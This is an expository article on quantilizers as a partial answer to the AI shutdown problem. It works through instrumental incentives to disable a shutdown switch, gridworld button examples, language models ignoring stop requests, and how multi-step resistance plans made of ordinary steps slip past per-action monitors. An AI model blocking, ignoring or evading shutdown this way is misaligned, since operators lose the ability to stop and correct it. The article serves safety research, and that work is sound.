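# Quantilizers and incentives to resist shutdown

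## The shutdown problem and how a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer is an artificial agent that picks at random from the better options a person might plausibly take, instead of always taking the best option it can find. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2016 to get useful work from an agent whose instructions contain mistakes. The shutdown problem is the difficulty of building a capable agent that stops when its operators tell it to. People seldom resist an order to stop work, so a quantilizer that samples from what people do should seldom resist one either.

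A quantilizer is usually compared with a maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest score. An action's score is its expected utility, which measures how well the action would serve the task, averaged over the possible outcomes. Designers write the scoring rule or train it into the agent, and the rule may leave out things they care about.

### Why almost any task gives a reason to avoid shutdown

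Suppose a maximizer expects a score of 10 if it keeps running and 2, for work already done, if it stops now. An order to stop is coming, and the agent can disable the switch first by giving up some of its score. It does so whenever it would give up less than 8, because it would still end up with more than 2. If the order has only an even chance of coming, leaving the switch alone is worth 6 on average, so the agent will give up at most 4 to disable it. In general, the most it will give up is the difference in score between running and stopping, multiplied by how much it can reduce the probability of shutdown. This calculation doesn't depend on what the task is or on any fear of death.

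Very different final goals make the same few intermediate goals useful, and staying switched on is one of them. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*). Steve Omohundro wrote in 2008 that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off" (quoted in Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*). In 2012, Nick Bostrom made the more general claim that agents that place no value on their own survival would still find it useful under a fairly wide range of conditions.

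Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help with most of what people want, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent may likewise have several goals, and an action that serves one may damage the others. In the calculation above, a score that deducted 9 units for defying an operator would make disabling the switch worth at most 1, and the maximizer would stop. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow goes further, arguing that we should not consider an agent with randomly selected desires more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival.

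Clark answers Gallow without appealing to random desires. If a task takes time, it follows from the task itself that stopping the agent early makes the task go worse. But Clark concedes that knowing this without knowing how much worse shows only that the agent has an incentive to keep running, and doesn't predict what it will do. The modest claim that almost any task that needs the agent running gives it a reason to keep running therefore survives the criticism, but whether that reason wins depends on the rest of the score. This offers little reassurance to a designer who suspects that the score is incomplete, since the missing part may be what would have decided the outcome.

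Adding the missing deduction can give an agent a reason to prevent shutdown requests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows this on a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves from tile to tile. The agent has to reach a target, and its path crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the board disables these requests. With the plain score, the best policy is to walk straight to the target and ignore any request. If the designers penalize ignoring requests, the best policy is to take a detour to the button. If they reward stopping instead, the agent loops back over the tile to trigger requests that would not otherwise have come.

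On such a small board, the designers could also penalize using the button. Hudson argues that this does not scale, because nobody can list every way of preventing a signal in a more complex setting, and the agent may notice ways the designers missed.

Hudson's board also shows why two kinds of disobedience need separate names. *Carrying on* means ignoring the request and walking on, while *blocking* means pressing the button or otherwise interfering with the means of shutdown. *Shutdown resistance* covers both. Current language models mostly stop when told. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding work and tested seven models. It found non-compliance in 0.8% to 3.6% of responses, depending on the set of tasks, and some models cited unfinished work.

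### What a solution has to do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard statement of the problem. It defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and it lists four minimum criteria. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

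Shutdown is the simplest kind of correction, so they study it as a miniature of the whole. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then acts again. They look for a utility function that meets five demands:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the press about.
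4. It builds subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects it pursues its ordinary task.

Demands 2 and 3 are hard to meet together. In the earlier calculation, stopping was worth 2 and running was worth 10, so the maximizer gave up some value to stay on. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 15, the agent would instead give up as much as 5 to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent has no reason to cause or prevent shutdown only if shutdown is worth exactly 10, and that figure shifts whenever the agent's prospects change.

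Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction term, called utility indifference, that keeps the two cases equal at all times. The agent will then give up nothing to get one outcome rather than the other, but it also has no reason to ensure that the successors it builds will shut down. In their example, an agent is writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when someone presses the button takes a little extra effort, and the agent won't make that effort if it loses nothing from a failed shutdown. They concluded that no known proposal met all five requirements, and that later solutions might have to abandon utility maximization altogether. The quantilizer, which appeared the following year, does not maximize utility.

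Thornley later shortens the list, asking for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's theorems concern this shorter list and cover a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers. Thornley acknowledges in a footnote that corrigibility in the 2015 sense also includes repairing the button and carrying the behaviour over to successors. Hudson keeps all five demands. The fourth, about successors, matters here too, since an agent that obeys every stop order while a program it wrote ignores them has not really stopped. The problem is then to build an agent that stops when told, neither prevents nor causes the order, passes this behaviour on to whatever it builds, and stays useful. Without the last demand the problem would be trivial, because an agent that never did anything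 would satisfy the others.

Thorstad (2026) revises the demands more substantially in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, stating them relative to a set of circumstances because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. Thorstad also replaces the button with a request, which might arrive by any channel, and drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions were leading to catastrophe might do well to encourage its operators to stop it. Thorstad is interested in the catastrophic cases.

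The relative version is the natural one for a design modelled on human behaviour. How often people resist being stopped depends on the kind of order and the situation. A clerk told to leave a spreadsheet unfinished will nearly always do so, but a surgeon told to walk away in the middle of an operation probably will not. The rate for a given kind of order in a given situation is the *base rate* of resistance, and any estimate of what a quantilizer would do has to start from it.

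### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a score, like any maximizer, and two further ingredients. The *base distribution* assigns a probability to each available action, often the probability that a person in the same position would take it. The *quantile size*, written q, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of the base distribution the agent keeps. The choice then runs as follows:

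1. List the available actions with their base probabilities.
2. Rank them by score, best first.
3. Go down the ranking, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q, and discard everything below that point.
4. Draw one action at random from what is left, in proportion to its base probability.

Suppose an agent's task is to lower a household's heating bill, and its score measures only the size of the next bill. Five actions are available. The table gives the probability that a person would take each action, its score, and the probability that different kinds of agents would take it.

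| Action | Base probability | Score | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the meter | 1% | 9 | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Replace the boiler | 14% | 7 | 28% | 90% | 0% |
| Seal the windows | 30% | 5 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn the thermostat down | 40% | 3 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Do nothing | 15% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average score** | **3.8** | | **5.4** | **7.2** | **9** |

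With q = 0.1, the agent samples from the top 10% of the base distribution. Tampering with the meter accounts for one percentage point of that 10%, and installing a new boiler accounts for the other nine. The boiler's remaining five points of base probability fall below the cutoff. The agent therefore has a 90% chance of installing a new boiler and a 10% chance of tampering with the meter.

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and B(a) the total base probability of all actions ranked above it. If a fits entirely within the top fraction q (B(a) + γ(a) ≤ q), the quantilizer takes it with probability γ(a)/q. If B(a) ≥ q, the quantilizer never takes it. If a straddles the cut, the quantilizer takes it with the remaining probability, (q − B(a))/q. For the boiler, this is (0.10 − 0.01)/0.10, or 90%. Actions with equal scores at the cut share the remaining probability in proportion to their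 base probabilities.

At q = 1 the agent discards nothing and imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0 it behaves more like a maximizer, and in this example it already acts like one at q = 0.01, where tampering makes up the entire kept fraction. Intermediate values are more attractive. At q = 0.1 the agent's average score is 7.2, nearly twice what imitation gets, and it tampers 10% of the time, whereas a maximizer would always tamper. That is still a lot of fraud, because tampering is ten times as likely as its 1% probability in the base distribution, the largest factor by which any action's probability can grow at this q.

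If an agent has too many options to list, it can draw a large number of samples from the base distribution, score them, and pick one at random from the best tenth. This takes a lot of computation when q is very small, because the agent discards nearly all of the samples.

### The origin of the proposal and the hope for shutdown

Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, was published in the papers of the 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*, held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It addresses the problem of a score that leaves out things that matter. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer set to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is error-tolerant because the score guides the agent towards good outcomes,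 possibly by new routes, while the base distribution keeps it near things that people actually do. MIRI gives the example of a system for curing cancer that could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A score that counted only cancer cases would rank this plan highly, but people would almost never carry it out, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to.

Quantilization refines satisficing, an older idea in which an agent settles for any action that scores well enough. A well-known flaw of satisficing is that it allows the agent to build a maximizer to do the work, because that would also score well enough. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this flaw if its base distribution assigns very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer.

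MIRI applies the same reasoning to seizing control of resources, another of the convergent goals, and the reasoning carries over directly to shutdown. Suppose people in some job block a stop order once in 10,000 times. A maximizer with the incentive worked out above blocks whenever blocking is easy enough. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the same score blocks at most once in 1,000 times, even if blocking ranks highest.

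The incentive to avoid shutdown remains in this example. Running is still worth 10 and stopping 2, so blocking still ranks high. This is a compromise by the standard of Soares and colleagues, who wanted agents in which the incentive never arises. They compared penalty terms to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. That comparison fits a quantilizer less well than a penalized maximizer. The maximizer still searches at full strength for a way around the penalty, whereas a quantilizer is unlikely to get around the switch by an exotic method that hardly anyone would try.

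The protection depends as much on the quantile size as on the base distribution. The figure of one in 10,000 was an assumption, and the real one depends on whose behaviour the distribution describes, in what situation, and how faithfully. With the same base rate and q = 0.0001, a quantilizer that ranks blocking first blocks every time. The protection also requires *reflective stability*, which means that an agent would keep its way of choosing if it could change itself or build a successor. A quantilizer that rewrote itself as a maximizer would lose the protection from then on.

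## What the quantilizer theorem guarantees about one decision

The tenfold limit in the heating example is one case of a general rule. The probability that a quantilizer takes any given action is at most 1/q times that action's probability under the base distribution, even if the score is badly wrong.

### Why no action grows by more than 1/q

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, with γ(a) and B(a) as before. For every action, Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q. It equals γ(a)/q if the action fits entirely within the top fraction q, and 0 if the action is below the cut. An action that straddles the cut has Q(a) = (q − B(a))/q. For such an action, B(a) + γ(a) is greater than q, so q − B(a) is less than γ(a), and Q(a) is less than γ(a)/q.

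In every case, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) calls this the quantilizer property. The rule for sharing probability among tied actions keeps each of those actions within the same limit, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) includes that rule in a single formula.

The score doesn't appear in the inequality. It determines which actions are kept, but doesn't affect the choice among them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. The quantile size determines how much of the heap remains. If the agent keeps 100 of 1,000 apples, the rotten one may be among them, and the chance of picking it would then rise from 1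 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

The same bound covers groups of actions, because their probabilities add. If people block a stop order, by any method, with total probability p, the quantilizer blocks it with probability at most p/q. This partly answers Hudson's worry that nobody can list every way of preventing a shutdown signal, because applying the bound requires only the total probability. For example, if people use each of a thousand methods once in ten million orders, they block one order in 10,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 blocks at most one in 1,000.

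When p is as large as q, p/q is 1 or more and the bound rules nothing out.

### Costs, and the best score under the same cap

Suppose each action has a cost c(a), zero or greater, that the score ignores. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows the costs. MIRI gives it as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. For example, if one in 1,000 responses from the base distribution blocks a stop order, and each block does $5,000 of damage, the base distribution costs an average of $5 per order and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 costs an average of at most $50.

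Conversely, an agent can guarantee the cost limit for every possible cost only if it takes each action a with probability at most γ(a)/q. If it took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, it would exceed the limit if the whole cost fell on that action.

No agent that respects this cap gets a higher average score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

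The theorem distinguishes quantilizing from other ways of staying close to human behaviour. One alternative adds a bonus for human-like actions to the score, but the agent still takes the single action with the highest total. If people choose that action once in 10,000 times, the agent has multiplied its probability by 10,000, and Carey shows that hidden losses can then become arbitrarily large as the number of possible actions grows. A commenter on the introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that the important idea was the proof that quantilizing is the best available choice for someone who knows nothing about the hidden costs except that the base distribution keeps them low on average. The commenter does not consider keeping an agent near a safe policy the important idea, since training language models from human feedback already penalizes drifting from the original model.

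A designer who knows more than that condition assumes can do better, for instance by deleting known methods of blocking shutdown from the base distribution before the agent samples from it. Quantilizing has no advantage in the extreme case where the agent has well-calibrated beliefs about what its designers want. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from a team at the AI Safety Camp research programme, points out that such an agent should maximize expected utility, since its beliefs already allow for errors in the score. The case for quantilizing depends on distrust of both the score and the agent's estimate of how wrong the score might be.

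Recent theory supports the distrust. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves that in a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a powerful maximizer can end up in the worst state even if its score agrees with human values about every state but one. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. The agent's score matches the first three values but gives the collision a 1, so a maximizer chooses the collision.

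Quantilizing helps here only if the base distribution is good. If that distribution gives all four settings equal probability, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses the collision half the time and the best setting otherwise. If it instead matches the choices of signallers who would cause a collision once in a million times, a quantilizer with the same q causes one at most once in 500,000 times.

Cross and colleagues prove that such scores exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. As a possible way forward, they suggest that quantilizers could be easier to correct than maximizers, which might try to get around the correction, but they don't prove this.

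### Hidden benefits can break the cost guarantee

So far the costs have been zero or greater, so the score could leave out harms but not benefits. Carey drops that restriction and models an action's true value as its score plus a hidden part, which can be positive or negative. Carey assumes only that human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that the hidden part averages at least −k over the base distribution. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still show it in practice.

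If the hidden part can never exceed some ceiling c, a quantilizer's average true value is at least

average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

If there are no hidden benefits, c = 0 and the bound reduces to the earlier result. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is then at most 10. If the ceiling on hidden benefits is c = 5 instead, the maximum hidden loss rises to 10 + 45 = 55.

The extra 45 arises because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose 90% of what people do has a hidden benefit of 5, and the other 10% has a hidden harm of 55. The average is 4.5 − 5.5 = −1, so the demonstrations look adequate. If the harmful actions happen to get the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only those, and the average hidden loss is 55.

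The guarantee weakens as the ceiling rises and disappears when there is no ceiling. Carey proves that when hidden values are unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. When benefits are unlimited but harms have a floor, either imitating or maximizing has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and every quantilizer in between has a weaker one. MIRI mentions a practical version of the problem, in which quantilizers behave poorly because ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An agent running a long, open-ended project may well be in this position, because small choices can have large effects years later.

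None of this affects the bound on probability, because benefits elsewhere can't offset how often an act happens. If the base distribution blocks shutdown with probability p, a quantilizer blocks it with probability at most p/q, whatever the hidden values are. This is the more useful of the two guarantees for shutdown, but it doesn't limit how much harm each block does or how much good the agent gives up by discarding the rest of the base distribution.

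### A stop order with 1,000 responses

Suppose an operator orders an agent to stop, and the agent's base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely human responses. The person complies in 900, carries on working in 99, and in one blocks the order by disabling the means of giving it. The agent is scored only on finishing the task, so blocking ranks first because it makes finishing most certain, followed by carrying on and then complying.

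With q = 0.5, the agent keeps the 500 best responses: the one case of blocking, all 99 cases of carrying on, and 400 of the 900 cases of complying. It then picks one at random. The table shows the result for different quantile sizes.

| q | Responses kept | Blocks | Carries on | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% | 19.8% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
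| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The probability of blocking equals the bound in every row, as it does for any act with the highest score. A designer who suspects that the score favours blocking should therefore treat p/q as a forecast of how likely blocking is. The incentive to block remains, and the quantilizer blocks less often than a maximizer only because blocking makes up so little of what it samples from.

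At q = 0.1, the agent blocks shutdown only once in 100 orders, but it never complies. The kept fraction consists entirely of the 100 responses in which people resisted, and in nearly all of these the person just carried on. Since people resist 10% of the time in this example, the bound on resistance of any kind is 10%/0.1 = 100%, which rules nothing out. The theorem gives useful protection against rare acts such as sabotaging a switch, but very little against the common human habit of finishing something first. For an operator who needs the agent to stop right away, an agent that always ignores the order may be nearly as bad as one that disables the switch.

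Raising q lowers the bound on how often the quantilizer resists, but never below 10%, the rate under pure imitation. If the operators will accept resistance at most once in 100 orders, no value of q can guarantee that rate, and they would need a base distribution that resists less often. The 10% is an assumption, and measured rates for people and language models vary widely with the situation.

The ranking matters as much as the base rates. If the score ranks complying first, perhaps because it deducts enough for defying an operator, the agent complies every time for any q up to 0.9. At q = 0.95 it keeps 950 responses, all 900 cases of complying and 50 others, so it complies 94.7% of the time. With this ranking, lowering q toward 0.9 makes the agent more obedient, and a maximizer would always comply. The bound protects against a wrong score, so a designer who could be sure that complying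 ranked first wouldn't need it.

A score could also rank carrying on first, complying second and blocking last. This is plausible where the agent can ignore an order and disabling the switch would take time away from the task. At q = 0.1, such an agent carries on 99% of the time, complies 1% of the time and never blocks, so an audit that looked only for sabotage would find no problem.

### The base rate has to be conditional on the order

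In the example, p is the share of people who block a stop order once they have received one. Using the share of all working situations in which people block one would seriously understate the risk. Suppose a stop order comes in one working situation in 10,000, and one in 1,000 people who receive it block it. Blocking then happens in one situation in 10 million, and dividing by q = 0.1 gives a bound of one in a million. But the agent chooses after the order has arrived, from the things people do in that position, so it can block with probability up to 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher.

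An agent that expects an order may also act before it comes, like the agent on Hudson's board that detours to the button. The base rate for that decision is the share of people who would interfere with the means of shutdown when they expect the order. This share may differ from the share among people who have just heard the order.

An average over different kinds of order can also hide a high risk in one kind. Suppose 99% of orders interrupt office work, where one person in 100,000 would block the order, and 1% interrupt an emergency, where one person in 10 would. The average base rate is about 1 in 1,000, so with q = 0.1 the overall bound on the quantilizer's chance of blocking an order is about 1%. The bound is 1 in 10,000 for office work but 100% for emergencies. The overall bound is correct, but almost all of the risk it allows is in emergencies, where a failure to stop may matter most.

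### Choosing the quantile size

A smaller q raises the agent's average score but also allows more harm from errors in the score. In the heating example from the previous section, tampering with the meter had a base probability of 1% and the highest score. Suppose it also has a hidden cost, in the same units as the score. The table gives the agent's average score, followed by its average true value for hidden costs of 10 and 50 points.

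| q | Average score | True value, hidden cost 10 | True value, hidden cost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.45 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.15 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.0 | −1.0 | −41.0 |

With a hidden cost of 10, the best choice is q = 0.15, where the agent keeps every case of replacing the boiler. With a hidden cost of 50, the best choice is q = 0.45, where the agent also keeps every case of sealing the windows. The score rises steadily down the table, even after the true value has started to fall, so a designer who watches only the score will always see a reason to lower q a little more.

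How soon the true value starts to fall depends on how the score's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states the result for an optimizer that keeps only the top fraction of options by score, as a quantilizer does. If the true goal has heavier tails than the error, so that very high scores usually reflect very good options, keeping a smaller fraction continues to help. As the error's tails get heavier, keeping a smaller fraction first stops helping and then does harm. Blocking a shutdown could well be one of these large, rare errors.

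For shutdown, the designers can instead start from t, the highest rate of blocking they will tolerate. Then p/q must be no more than t, so q must be at least p/t. With a base rate p of 1 in 10,000 and a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, q can be as low as 0.1. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same tolerance, q has to be 1, so the agent can only imitate the base distribution.

This limits how capable a safe quantilizer can be. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests thinking of a quantilizer with q = 0.001 as roughly as intelligent as a one-in-1,000 person, but warns against relying too much on the comparison. If the comparison holds, quantilizing at that level gives no protection against any act that one person in 1,000 would commit.

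#### Counting in bits

A natural measure of the strength of a quantilizer's search is log₂(1/q) bits, because each halving of q makes the selection twice as strict. This is 1 bit at q = 0.5, about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and about 10 bits at q = 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ scores as well as a maximizer limited to strategies that can be described in n bits, up to a constant number of bits, at least when the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions.

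Under such a distribution, any strategy that fits into n bits has a base probability of at least roughly 1/2ⁿ. The best of these strategies is therefore common enough that a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will do at least as well. Conversely, the maximizer can choose from a fixed pseudo-random list of samples from the base distribution. If the list has a few times 2ⁿ entries, at least one will almost certainly be from the top 1/2ⁿ of the distribution, and specifying its position takes only about n bits.

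Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output to a few bits and found it unsatisfactory. The quantilizer's equivalence to such an AI is weaker evidence than it seems that quantilizers are no better, because the equivalence concerns how well the two agents score and depends on a base distribution built around short descriptions. "Disable the switch" is a very short description, so a maximizer limited to a few bits could easily choose it. When the base distribution describes human behaviour, an act with base rate p among people requires log₂(1/p) bits, and each bit that the agent is short halves the bound on the act's probability. Blocking at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 13.3 bits. An agent with q = 0.1 has 3.3, so it is about 10 bits short, which gives the familiar limit of about 1 in 1,000.

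A quantilizer's protection comes from capping the probability of each action separately. Its KL divergence from its base distribution, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is also at most log₂(1/q) bits. That limit would not be enough by itself, because another agent could stay within it while greatly raising the probability of one action. In the example with 1,000 responses, an agent allowed 3.3 bits of KL divergence could block about 43% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 blocks 1% of the time.

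#### Deriving q instead of setting it by hand

A few proposals would calculate the cutoff from what the designers know about the score's reliability. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that can visit every state of its world and stay in any of them. Observed rewards run from 0 to 1 and are false in a small share ε of the states. The agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold. If high rewards are common enough, the best threshold is 1 − √ε.

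With 0.1% of states corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, and at least 3.2% of all states meet it. Even if every corrupt state is among them, the agent has at most a 3.2% chance of ending up in one, and its average loss compared with a perfectly informed agent is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, ordinary reward maximizers can lose nearly everything.

The agent in this proposal keeps all states above a reward threshold, no matter how few there are, so its safety depends on many good states scoring above it. If blocking were the only response to a stop order that scored above 0.97, the agent would block every time. A quantilizer avoids this by keeping a fixed fraction of the base distribution. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns about its environment.

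In Gillen's approach, the designers take a sample of ordinary human behaviour that they didn't use in training, compare the agent's estimates of value with the true values, and calculate an upper limit on the average error. By the cost theorem, a quantilizer's average error is at most 1/q times that limit. For each q, the designers can then work out the lowest true value consistent with the evidence, and choose the q that makes it highest. If they measure the error as an average distance between estimated and true value, the best policy is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's measure, which depends on how much probability the agent gave to the true value, the best policy sometimes also cuts off the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy to trust and where actions that block shutdown might well be found.

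The difficulty for shutdown is that rare acts seldom appear in samples of ordinary behaviour. If people block one shutdown order in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no blocking, and would then provide almost no information about how wrong the score is for blocking. Gillen also concedes that a derived limit still restricts what the agent can do, and that people will be tempted to bypass it.

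## What happens to the guarantee over many decisions

The limit of p/q covers one choice, but an agent that works for several days makes thousands. Its designers can apply a quantilizer to these choices in two ways, which are the same for a single choice but very different over a long run. The agent can quantilize each action, drawing afresh from the top fraction q every time it acts, or it can quantilize once, at the start, over whole *policies*. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation that might come up, including a stop order.

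### Risk from single acts

Suppose an agent acts once a minute for a week, or about 10,000 times. At each step, a person in its place would block shutdown with probability one in a million. The chance that the person blocks shutdown at least once in the week is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. If the agent quantilizes each action with q = 0.1, it blocks shutdown with probability at most one in 100,000 per step. Its chance of doing so at least once in the week is at most 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%.

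The agent is still at most 1/q, or ten, times as likely to block as the person. But the person's own risk has grown from one in a million to one in 100, so the agent's could be as high as one in ten. A designer who will accept a 5% chance of blocking per week needs a q of about 0.2, and one who will accept only 1% needs a q of 1, which means the agent simply imitates the person.

This calculation assumes that the base rate stays at one in a million whatever the agent has done. Quantilizing every action gradually moves the agent into situations that people seldom reach, where they might behave differently. If the agent spends 1,000 steps in situations where a person would block once in 10,000 times, the bound for those steps alone is about 63%. A designer who measured the base rate over ordinary working weeks would have no warning of this.

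### Plans made of ordinary steps

Some kinds of resistance take several steps. If a plan has k steps, the probability p that a person carries it out is the product of the steps' base rates, each conditional on the earlier steps. An agent that quantilizes each action can multiply each rate by 1/q, so the probability of the whole plan can rise to p × (1/q)^k.

Suppose a plan has five steps, and people who have taken the earlier steps take the next one about 4% of the time. People then complete the plan about once in ten million times. With q = 0.1, the agent can take each step about 40% of the time, so it can complete the plan about 1% of the time. That is 100,000 times the base rate, compared with at most ten times for a single decision.

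The problem is worse when each step is more common. If people take each step 10% of the time and each step ranks first, it fills the whole kept fraction, so the agent is certain to take every step and complete the plan, whether the plan has five steps or 50.

A check on single actions doesn't catch such a plan. Suppose a monitor stops any action that people take less than once in 1,000 times. Every step in the example passes, because only the combination is rare. To catch the plan, the monitor would have to stop actions that people take one time in 25, which would interrupt a lot of normal work.

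The agent reaches these figures only if every step ranks high because of where it leads. If the score counted only immediate results, the early steps would get no extra points. Even when the score includes later results, the agent is under some restraint if it correctly predicts its own later choices. In the first section's example, running was worth 10 and stopping 2, so avoiding an otherwise certain shutdown was worth 8. An agent about to take the first of five steps has only about a 2.5% chance of completing the other four, so that step is worth about 0.2 points to it, and many ordinary actions might be worth more. With steps at 10%, this restraint disappears because the agent can count on completing the remaining steps.

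A commenter on Altair's *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) points out that a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is not a 99th-percentile policy. The commenter thinks this may not be all bad, since an agent meant to cure cancer must do something people are unlikely to do. But such an agent no longer has the quantilizer's guarantee. A commenter on *Explained simply* gives the same warning about an agent that quantilizes each day of stock trading separately, because correlations between days can compound into a result worse than the one-day limit.

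### Drawing one policy for the whole run

Quantilizing once over policies restores the single factor of 1/q. The agent follows any policy at most 1/q times as often as people would, so the same limit applies to any event in the run, however many steps lead up to it. The five-step plan with a base rate of one in ten million now has a probability of at most one in a million. Carey treats multi-step tasks this way, reading the "actions" in the theorem as policies.

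Drawing one policy for the whole week does not improve the guarantee when a single act is enough to block shutdown. The person in the first example had a 1% chance of blocking at some point in the week, so an agent that draws one policy with q = 0.1 has a chance of at most 10%, compared with 9.5% from quantilizing each action.

The drawback is a smaller improvement over the person. Suppose a run consists of 100 tasks, each needing one action, and the person's scores on the tasks are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The table compares three agents.

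| Method | Average gain over the person | Largest factor, one act | Largest factor, five-step plan | Largest factor, 100-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action, q = 0.1 | 175 points | 10 | 100,000 | 10^100 |
| Whole policy, q = 0.1 | 17.5 points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Each action, q = 0.977 | 5.5 points | 1.02 | 1.12 | 10 |

The second agent gains only a tenth as much as the first. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over 100 tasks, so the best tenth of runs are only slightly better per task than an average run. In general, the gain grows with the square root of the number of tasks. The gain would be larger if some people were consistently better than others, because the best runs would then come mostly from them. The third agent gains the least. It spreads the same overall factor of ten across the 100 actions by discarding only the worst 2.3% of options each time.

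MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, in which an agent faces one choice after another. As the table shows, an agent that quantilizes each round can lose almost all of its guarantee against harms that build up over several rounds, while one that quantilizes the whole series does little better than the person.

Taylor also explored a special case that avoids the dilemma. If the rounds are independent, and both scores and hidden costs add up from round to round, the agent can quantilize each round separately and keep its expected total cost to at most 1/q times the person's. Sorting a hundred unrelated parcels might meet these conditions, but resistance that takes several steps doesn't, because the harm comes from the combination of steps.

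*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) concludes that quantilizing suits tasks where it is enough to outperform a human demonstrator by a small factor. It places fully general, autonomous work among the cases where only imitation has a guarantee. The longer an agent runs unattended, the closer its work comes to that description.

#### What a policy chosen in advance does with a stop order

Drawing a whole policy has an advantage for shutdown that the bound doesn't capture. In the previous section's example, 10% of people resisted a stop order, and an agent that quantilized its response with q = 0.1 resisted every time. The ranking depended only on whether people resisted, because nothing else was at stake at that moment.

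An agent that picks its policy before the run ranks policies on everything they do. If there is a 1% chance of a stop order and resisting it would be worth 8 points, a policy of resisting adds only 0.08 points to the expected score. If policies otherwise differ by a couple of points, for reasons unrelated to stop orders, about 10.6% of the top tenth are resisters, compared with 10% of people in general. The advantage of choosing a policy in advance shrinks as stop orders become more likely. The worst-case bound is still 100%, because the resisters might also be the best workers.

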